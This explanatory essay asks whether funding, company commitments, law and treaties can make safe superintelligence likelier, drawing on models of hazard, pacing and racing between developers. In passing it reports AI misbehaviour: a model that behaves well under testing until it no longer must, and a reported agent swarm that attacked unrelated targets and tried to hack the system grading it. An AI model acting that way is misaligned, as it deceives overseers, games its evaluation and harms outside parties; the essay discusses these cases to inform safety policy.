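# Can institutional changes make safe superintelligence more likely than unsafe superintelligence?

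## What would it mean for institutions to tip the balance towards safety?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, but several large companies are trying to. The main technical worry is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. If people built a system far more capable than themselves and it pursued other goals, they might not be able to correct it or turn it off.

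Most alignment research tries to change the AI itself, for example through better training methods. Institutional change alters the rules, incentives, funding and organisations that shape how people develop AI. The debate mostly concerns four kinds of institutional change.

- Funding. A government or a foundation can pay for research into making AI safe, or withdraw money from research that makes it more dangerous.
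- Company commitments. In September 2026 six large AI and chip companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia among them, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise to adopt four layers of safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.
- Law. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals, wants the US government to regulate how frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) use their compute, meaning their chips, data centres and electricity. One version in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves about 5% for making models more capable.
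- International agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, while people keep the use of today's safe applications.

Whether institutional changes could make safe superintelligence more likely than unsafe depends partly on what counts as "safe". In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of avoiding failure, both of which require that humanity not lose control. In "victory", humanity also gets the main benefits of superintelligence, while in "costly non-failure" it gives up some of them, for instance by not building superintelligence.

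Institutions could make safe superintelligence more likely than unsafe superintelligence even if the most likely outcome is that nobody builds superintelligence. For example, a treaty might leave a 20% chance of safe superintelligence, a 10% chance of unsafe superintelligence, and a 70% chance that nobody builds it. That would please someone who wants an indefinite halt, but not someone counting on superintelligence to cure diseases.

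"Unsafe" also covers more than misalignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to dangerous AI development, names four kinds of catastrophe: loss of control, misuse by malicious or reckless people, war between great powers, and permanent authoritarian rule. Solving alignment would deal with loss of control but could leave the other three in place. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan from July 2026, warns that if a company did align its superintelligence, a handful of people, or one person, might command the only such system for some months.

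### Steering a technology without stopping it

In this field, the idea that society can steer dangerous technologies by changing the order in which they arrive comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2002 paper on existential risks argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance. With something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach of a ban could destroy humanity. But governments and funders can affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. In biology, that means developing vaccines and sensors first and delaying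 biological weapons as long as possible.

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to answer the complaint that such steering is futile. He stated the complaint most precisely as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that as long as research does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *Differential technological development*, an introduction compiled from his writings, gives his reply that even if the conjecture is true, money still influences when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also noticed that scientists call funding cuts pointless because somebody else will do the work, but never turn down an increase on the same grounds.

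Self-interest may not be the only reason for that double standard. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that sponsors it and a larger harm to everyone. If others will build it regardless, even a fairly altruistic government may decide to sponsor it to get the benefit. This is a simple version of the argument for racing, and it shows why someone can accept that a technology is harmful overall and still pay for it.

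The conjecture is weaker than it sounds because it sets no deadline, so a capability could arrive in three years or three hundred and still satisfy it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) also argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly in 2002. Door locks are worth having even though they do not stop a determined burglar. Public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that companies plausibly developed them much later or not at all. There are also chokepoints in supply. ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, restricted its sales to China under American pressure, and people in the industry have told Nielsen that its lead is surprisingly hard to copy.

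Nielsen's more serious objection is that well-informed people often cannot agree on which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one can strike first with less fear of retaliation. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with superintelligence, or might give companies and governments a way to control them. Superintelligence itself is the most awkward case. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed it among the technologies worth getting early. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually and that it would help them deal with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence makes matters worse if it helps attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would call it protective. A funder who follows Bostrom's principle therefore needs to keep checking whether a project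 is protective or dangerous.

By 2011 these general ideas had turned into questions about AI. Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, published a catalogue of open problems called *So You Want to Save the World*. He said the job belonged to mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers, and most of his problems were technical. But under the heading "strategy" he asked what kinds of differential development to encourage, how to lower the risk of an AI arms race, how to attract funding, and how safety researchers should deal with governments and corporations. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his 2012 list of 25 questions, he asked but did not answer how difficult it would be to stabilise the world so that researchers could work on safe AI slowly (number 19), and how valuable strategy was compared with direct technical work (number 21).

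### Three things that have to keep pace

Carlsmith's essay gives these strategy questions a common structure. At any moment, a developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three factors decide whether that happens:

- Safety progress extends the range. It includes better control over what an AI system is motivated to do, and tighter limits on what it could do if it went wrong.
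- Risk evaluation locates both the range and the frontier, and forecasts where the next step would put them. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong here, as do safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next step would leave the range.

Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave in which patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it, and the self-control to melt it before walking on.

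Funding mostly supports safety progress, though it can also pay for risk evaluation. It does little for restraint unless a funder withdraws money from capability research. Company commitments affect only the factors they cover. The White House Accord provides for risk evaluation through audits, but it doesn't limit speed, so each signatory decides how much restraint to exercise. Law can address all three factors at once. In the AI Futures Project's proposal, the 25% floor is meant to promote safety progress and the 70% floor is meant to promote restraint, while auditors with deep access inside the companies would check both. The Project also suggests measuring capabilities so that the government can adjust the floors.

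International agreements exist mainly to extend restraint across borders. Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* separates restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that needs several. A company with a lead can use it to do safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, is comparatively optimistic about regulation, which binds every company in a country. He thinks restraint between countries is the hardest kind, because no world government exists to enforce it and creating one would bring its own dangers.

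None of the factors does much alone. A company that is willing to stop but cannot measure risk will not know when to stop. Good evaluation without restraint produces warnings that a company in a race can ignore. Restraint without safety progress only delays the problem, unless the extra time lowers the risk in some other way.

There is also a limit on what institutions can change. Carlsmith calls the technical facts about alignment the "problem profile": how often training produces deceptive systems, say, or how much capability developers must sacrifice to keep an AI's reasoning readable. Nature sets these and nobody knows them yet. Society controls only how well it responds. The overall chance of avoiding failure is then a weighted sum,

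P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure given that profile),

and institutions can change only the last term. If alignment turns out to be easy, they may not be needed. If it turns out to be close to impossible, then only the kind that prevents anyone from building superintelligence will help.

### Raising the odds and tipping them

"Institutions can make superintelligence safer" may mean that an institutional change raises the chance of a safe outcome, or that it makes a safe outcome more likely than not. People confuse these claims, though they require quite different evidence. A law that cut the chance of catastrophe from 95% to 80% would be extremely valuable, but catastrophe would still be more likely than not. Cutting the chance from 20% to 10% would not tip the balance either, because safety was already the likelier outcome. Carlsmith thinks it is sensible to pursue the first,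 more modest goal by improving society's response wherever an improvement is most valuable.

To see how much a change has to achieve, it helps to have the idea of a hazard. Gan defines it as the rate per month at which catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the monthly hazards over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is

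P = 1 − exp(−H).

The formula uses an exponential because the world has to survive each month in turn. With a hazard of 1% a month, the chance of surviving a year is 0.99¹², or about 89%. The formula gives the same answer, since H is 0.12 and P, the chance of not surviving, is about 11%.

Safety and catastrophe are equally likely when H is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The starting probability therefore determines how much of the hazard institutions would need to remove to reach that point.

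| Catastrophe probability at the start | Cumulative hazard H | Cut in H needed to reach 50% | Probability if H is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 77% | 78% |
| 75% | 1.39 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.29 | none | 13% |
| 10% | 0.11 | none | 5% |

Halving the hazard lowers the probability by 25 percentage points for someone who starts at 75%, which is the largest reduction possible from any starting point. The same halving lowers it by 17 points for someone who starts at 95% and by five points for someone who starts at 10%. A good deal of disagreement over whether a policy "matters" may therefore come from people's different starting estimates rather than from any dispute about the policy.

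Tipping the balance could be harder than the table suggests because the hazard may be very uneven over time. Gan's model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and he assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in roughly the last three. A law that halved the hazard for the first 15 months and then lapsed would remove only an eighth of the total, lowering a 75% catastrophe probability to about 70%.

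A figure of 75% may also reflect uncertainty about how hard alignment is, rather than a known level of danger. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that alignment is very hard, with H equal to 5, and a one-in-four chance that it is easy, with H equal to zero. The overall probability of catastrophe is still about 75%. But halving the hazard lowers it only to 69%, because catastrophe remains 92% likely in the hard case. Lowering it to 50% requires cutting the hazard by 78%. So if the danger depends mostly on unknown technical facts, institutions would have to reduce the hazard much more to tip the balance.

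### Where people start from

The AI Futures Project gave the 75% figure "for the sake of example", as what risk assessors might conclude about a full-speed takeoff lasting a year and a half, not as its own forecast. Gan uses it as an input for his model and says that it does not estimate the real risk, so his paper isn't independent evidence for the number. Greenblatt (2025) also gives 75%, for a world with almost no dedicated safety effort, but Ryan Greenblatt worked on *AI 2040*, and his other figures depend on what governments and companies do.

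*AI 2040* does not expect humans to keep effective control if the present race continues. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that loss of control is more likely than not under race conditions. His reasons are the speed of progress, the strangeness of the systems, and the difficulty of following what they do. He also fears that a misaligned model that understands its situation could behave well until it no longer had to, so testing would not expose the fault in time.

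MIRI is even more pessimistic. Its *Summary* of its governance research describes catastrophe and human extinction as the "likely" default, without giving a number. Its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title almost literally for superintelligence built with anything like current methods. They argue that developers grow these systems through training and cannot choose or inspect the goals that result. For a reader persuaded by this, the 95% row of the table is more accurate than the 75% row, and may still be too optimistic.

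Other estimates are far lower. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction tournaments, estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In AI Impacts' large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 10% when the question specified that humans had failed to control the AI. The second question describes a narrower event, which should be less likely, so the wording evidently affected the answers, and differences of a few points between such surveys mean little. Samotsvety's record is better evidence of forecasting skill, but only on questions that resolve within months or a few years.

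In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and they think ordinary safeguards can keep people in control along the way. Their case for slow adoption is stronger for hospitals, courts and factories than for AI companies, which can use a new model for AI research as soon as they have trained it. The AI Futures Project expects the danger to begin with that use.

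These figures measure different things. The 75% covers 18 months and assumes a full-speed takeoff, while Samotsvety's 25% runs to the end of the century and includes futures in which nobody builds AI that powerful. "Takeover" can also be defined in different ways. The AI Futures Project notes that one could date it from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or from when a billion people have died, by which time governments might have long since lost the power to respond.

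The difference in conditions can change the answer. A forecaster might give a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100, expect takeover only from superintelligence, and give a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence by then. This forecaster's probability of takeover, given that superintelligence is built by 2100, is 50%.

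## Would slower development make superintelligence safer?

Most proposals for pacing AI, or limiting how fast frontier capability grows, assume that extra time would make superintelligence safer. That depends on what people do with the time. Researchers may learn how to make later systems safe, but people would also be exposed for longer to systems that are already dangerous. Gan's takeoff model, published in November 2026, combines both effects.

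### What a month of delay does

In the model, a developer's compute doubles every six months, whatever the developer does. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of it for capability research (training stronger models), 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

Capability research moves the developer through the takeoff period, which is measured on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Quadrupling the research compute only doubles the pace. But the models help with the research, and with the same compute, it goes ten times as fast with a model at the top of the scale as with one at the bottom. Progress therefore accelerates, with the first half of the scale taking about 15 months and the second half taking three.

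If the developer halves its research share, from 50% to 25%, it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this short because the cut slows research by only 29% at any given capability and date, and the slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard from every later model. A month of research at the usual 5% share of compute cuts that hazard by 8.3%, and a year cuts it by about 64%. Extra compute speeds up this learning only modestly. A developer that put all its compute into safety research would learn only 2.7 times as fast as one at the usual share. Half of the learning at that share comes from watching deployed models, which needs no dedicated compute.

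The hazard has two sources, which Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger of having a capable model in use, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, because nobody can be sure beforehand how the new model will behave. This second hazard depends on how far capability advances and not on how long the advance takes. With S for the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard in any month is

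hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × pace) × exp(−S).

If the developer learns nothing from safety research, S stays at zero and delay makes catastrophe more likely. A slower developer takes the same steps, so its total step hazard is unchanged, but it spends more months at every level of capability and so accumulates more state hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, calculates the increase for two rules. Cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute would stretch the takeoff period to 30 months and raise the catastrophe probability by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring the developer to do its AI research with models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

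If safety research does work, a month's pause has a benefit as well as a cost. Gan writes its value, measured in cumulative hazard saved, as

value of a month = m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model that the developer keeps running while it waits. At the start of the takeoff period this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. That is roughly a twelfth of all the hazard in a full-speed takeoff. The value falls from then on and turns negative after 15.9 months. By that point the current model is itself dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The best time to stop is therefore well before the dangerous months, when stopping may look least necessary.

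### How much depends on the rate of learning

Gan calls this calibration illustrative. The AI Futures Project guessed that the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan models that arrangement as a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period, with compute held constant, and chooses the learning rate, the calibration's most important number, so that the pause produces 40%. The model is therefore not evidence that a year of safety research would remove almost two thirds of later hazard.

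It does show how much depends on that figure. Putting other learning rates into Gan's formula for the same pause, and keeping the full-speed probability at 75%, gives these results:

| Learning rate compared with Gan's | A year of research multiplies later hazard by | Catastrophe probability with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.36 | 40% |
| Half | 0.60 | 57% |
| A quarter | 0.77 | 67% |
| Zero | 1.00 | 76% |

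An early pause lowers the risk under almost any assumption about the learning rate. Because the first model in the period is much less dangerous than its successors, the pause helps as long as the learning rate is above about a fiftieth of the one Gan assumes. But for a one-year pause to bring the risk from 75% to below 50%, the learning rate must be at least 70% of Gan's.

### Can researchers learn enough from today's models?

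As Gan points out, nobody has estimated how much hazard a month of safety research actually removes. Some people argue that this rate has risen, most prominently Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have done much with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or hacking. Amodei compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

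Current models go wrong in ways worth studying. Amodei's main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the whole internet. He also believes that if developers had one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent them on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

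The incident shows that researchers now have real failures to examine, but not that they can fix them or that a fix would still work on a much stronger model. Gan sees Amodei's argument as a reason for optimism, but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they could rely on. Amodei also isn't neutral, because the coordinated slowdown he wants would bind Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic.

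Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues roughly that developers should hurry now and pause later, because researchers can learn more from models as they get stronger. Safety researchers have to guess how the critical system will work until they can probe it in a confined setting and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once the system exists, with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the critical system quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely.

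Gan's companion paper compares starting dates for a one-year pause in which the developer moves its research compute to safety. It makes the comparison under different assumptions about whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve and whether early knowledge still applies to later models.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the period | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Catastrophe probability if the pause starts at once | Catastrophe probability if it starts in the best month |
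|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when researchers learn more from stronger models and early lessons also go out of date, and even then it gains three points. Whether early lessons stay useful matters far more, because losing half of them roughly doubles the remaining risk. If Amodei is right about 2023, lessons from that year's models would have carried over very poorly.

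This comparison does not refute Bostrom, because his pause comes after the powerful system exists, which is about where Gan's model stops counting hazard. Bostrom and Gan also differ on how dangerous it is to keep such a system without deploying it. Bostrom's plan works if a developer can confine the system for a year at little risk. In Gan's model, a system near the top of the scale is very dangerous in every month that the developer runs it. Agents have attacked outside targets during ordinary work, which makes confinement look less reliable.

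### Is it safer to get through the danger quickly?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that delay can be dangerous because humanity already has technologies that could destroy it. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up across levels, so moving faster reduces it. Stopping forever at a level with any hazard would make eventual catastrophe certain.

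Growth can also reduce risk indirectly. A richer society gains less from further consumption and has more to lose, so it will give up more of its consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise as dangerous technologies appear, then fall once people can afford to control them. Faster growth would then bring the safer period sooner. In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

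Their slides also include a case in which acceleration is disastrous. Danger grows in proportion to technology, while safety policy improves with calendar time, so the hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the chance is zero.

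Much of the disagreement with Gan is therefore about whether protection depends on better technology or on the passing of time. Vaccines come from the same general progress that makes engineered viruses possible, which fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account. Alignment research depends on both, because better models help with it but people still need months to run experiments, find mistakes and agree on what the results mean.

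The December 2024 version of the argument, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, is about speeding up every sector at once. A different policy, one that slowed only frontier AI while medicine, safety research and the rest of the economy carried on, would keep many of the benefits they describe. They add that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds to the danger. People who want to slow AI development generally believe both conditions hold.

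Delay still leaves people exposed to dangers that superintelligence might have reduced, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined. A 75% probability of AI catastrophe over 18 months would easily meet that condition, but a 1% probability over a century might not.

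### What delay costs people alive today

Bostrom's main objection to a long delay is that people would keep dying from ordinary causes. About 62 million people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have risky surgery, when refusing it is also dangerous.

His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded, and people then died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

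(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the same formula would put it at 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas most pacing proposals would delay superintelligence by a few years. In Bostrom's timing models, launching immediately is best when the initial risk is low, and waiting less than ten years is usually best when it is high. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

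Bostrom's own assumptions can justify a short delay. In his model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, so each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a one-year delay. For someone who starts from a 10% probability of catastrophe, the delay is justified if it lowers that probability below about 7.7%. Even this threshold is too strict for a short delay, because about 62 million people die each year, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population. At that death rate, lowering the probability from 10% to 9.3% would be enough. The one-year pause in Gan's scenario lowers it by 35 percentage points.

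Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now, leaving future generations for other work. If they count, losing humanity's whole future is far worse than losing one generation, and he notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. Better medicine would also strengthen the case for waiting. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence.

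There is less reason to hurry if AI would make people richer but not extend their lives. *The Economics of p(doom) (2025)* models a planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. If the planner's relative risk aversion is above 1, meaning that the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, the planner accepts very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

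### Would stored-up compute make later progress more abrupt?

The 40% figure is based on a one-year pause in which compute stays fixed, but companies would probably keep installing chips. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. In that scenario, hardware and algorithms improve while training is stopped, and when the pause ends, AI advances explosively in a world that has had no chance to get used to weaker systems.

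In Gan's model, a developer that stops capability research for a year has four times as much compute when it starts again. It then crosses the whole capability scale in about 11 months instead of 18, so it finishes only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause.

In the model, a year-long pause at the start lowers the catastrophe probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it, because the developer later spends less time with dangerous models in use. But this result depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, which makes an advance equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a week. That seems optimistic, since people need time to notice a problem before the next model arrives. If step hazard instead rose with the square of the pace, making the same advance twice as fast would double the total hazard.

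A regulator could prevent the jump by keeping a limit in place after the pause. Following the original path a year late takes only 12.5% of the developer's compute, compared with 50% before, so the rest could go to safety research and customers. Gan also looks for the version that takes the least value from customers while keeping the hazard below about 5% a month. In that version, the developer spends 7.5 months entirely on safety research, then resumes capability research with 21% of its compute, leaving 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years but only 4.1% over five, and the probability of catastrophe is 8%.

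Those figures depend on the same learning rate as before, on early lessons carrying over fully to later models, and on companies obeying the limit despite pressure from rivals to break it. They also hold only if compute alone grew during the pause. If researchers kept finding better training methods, 12.5% of compute would produce faster progress than before, and the regulator would need to know about those methods to set the limit low enough.

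## Does competition between developers make disaster more likely?

The developer in the pause calculations above has no rivals, so it can stop for a year without losing customers. Real frontier developers have several rivals. If competition makes them go faster or take fewer precautions, a rule that binds them all could remove a danger that no company would remove alone. Philosophers and economists have built models of this problem, and the results depend heavily on how much the winner gains and what the companies know about each other.

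### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

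Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to challenge the leader as long as

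s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake it by taking fewer. Its safety level is therefore the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The second team then has the same expected payoff, 0.1, whether it wins with a safety level of 0.1 (a 10% chance of a payoff of 1) or loses (a 20% chance of a payoff of 0.5). Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level to 0.4.

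A more surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
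| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's gains only a little from cutting safety, because it may already be winning or may be too far behind for the cut to matter. But a team that knows it is just behind can be sure that a small cut will put it ahead. More information can also make teams safer. In the first row, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, because a team with a comfortable lead knows it doesn't need to take risks.

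These results hold only if teams choose their safety level once, without responding to each other, if precautions slow development, and if the first AI settles the contest. Complete ignorance was perhaps a fair description of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was, but it poorly describes companies that compete on public benchmarks.

### When a shared danger restrains rivals

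*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, a race. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Neither company is in danger while the more advanced one stays at or below the threshold. If that company goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In this model, pacing means both companies advance along the threshold at speed g.

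A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β). In the simplest case, the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. With a discount rate of r, the value of each company's future profits, as a multiple of its current profits, is

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

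racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which means

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by pacing, and the left-hand side is the danger they avoid.

Suppose that racing raises a company's profits by 10% a month, that a rival's racing lowers them by 6%, and that safety advances half as fast as AI development at full speed. Pacing together is then worth more to each company than racing together if racing carries a monthly risk of disaster above 2%. If that risk is 3% and the discount rate is 5% a month, pacing is worth about 33 months of current profits to each company, and racing about 25.

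The companies may still race. One of them might be slightly ahead, exactly on the safety threshold, and expect its rival to race whatever happens. It could avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to the speed of safety, but it would lose the full value of its forgone progress, (1 − g)α, because its rival wouldn't slow down too. In the example, slowing down while the rival races is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5% a month.

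An equilibrium is a set of plans that no company can improve on by changing only its own. The two cutoffs create three ranges:

- Below 2% a month, the companies race. Lasting restraint can't hold, because either company can guarantee itself more by racing.
- Between 2% and 5%, they may do either. If each expects the other to pace, and to race if it catches a rival cheating, both pace. If each expects the other to race regardless, both race.
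- Above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not, because a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

The middle range exists because of β. A company loses ground to its rival if it slows down alone, but not if both slow down together.

When the hazard rises as the companies get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

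Statements by chief executives fit the middle range. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are weak evidence, because an executive gives up nothing by supporting a pause that he expects never to happen.

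In the middle range, companies could restrain themselves if they had enough reason to trust each other, but AI companies may not be in that range. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each company's best choice whatever the others do. A government would then have to change the incentives, for example with penalties.

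In an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh study how much trust the companies need. In their model, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that the other might be irrational and never stop. In a version where both would gain from stopping together immediately, low trust makes disaster certain. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

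The companies in both papers care only about their own profits, so a disaster that kills everyone is no worse for them than going out of business. The low range is therefore much worse for everyone else than for the companies. In the example, the companies race at any hazard below 2% a month, which means up to a 21% chance of disaster each year. The cutoffs also rise with the money at stake, and both would double if profits responded twice as strongly to capability.

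Faster safety progress lowers these cutoffs, because companies that keep to the threshold give up less. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.4% and 1% a month. But companies already far above the threshold may keep racing even where pacing would have worked earlier, because they would remain in danger for a long time while safety caught up.

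*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies develop and deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. The main difference is that the winner gets nearly everything, so a company that falls behind has little left to lose in a catastrophe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two companies that stay level both keep earning, so they have more to lose. Armstrong's enmity has an effect similar to that of a winner-take-all prize, because the danger is greatest when losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

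### What secrecy does

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag, during which the model earns nothing, creates no danger and is hidden from the rival. A company that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival notices and responds. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes secret racing more tempting.

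In the same example, with a hazard of 3% a month, pacing can hold with a lag of up to about 12 months. With a hazard of 2.2%, just above the point where pacing becomes worthwhile, the limit is about two months. Pacing can hold with any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, but it can't hold at all if the hazard is below the lower one. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could gain by letting embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to their internal work, report on their progress.

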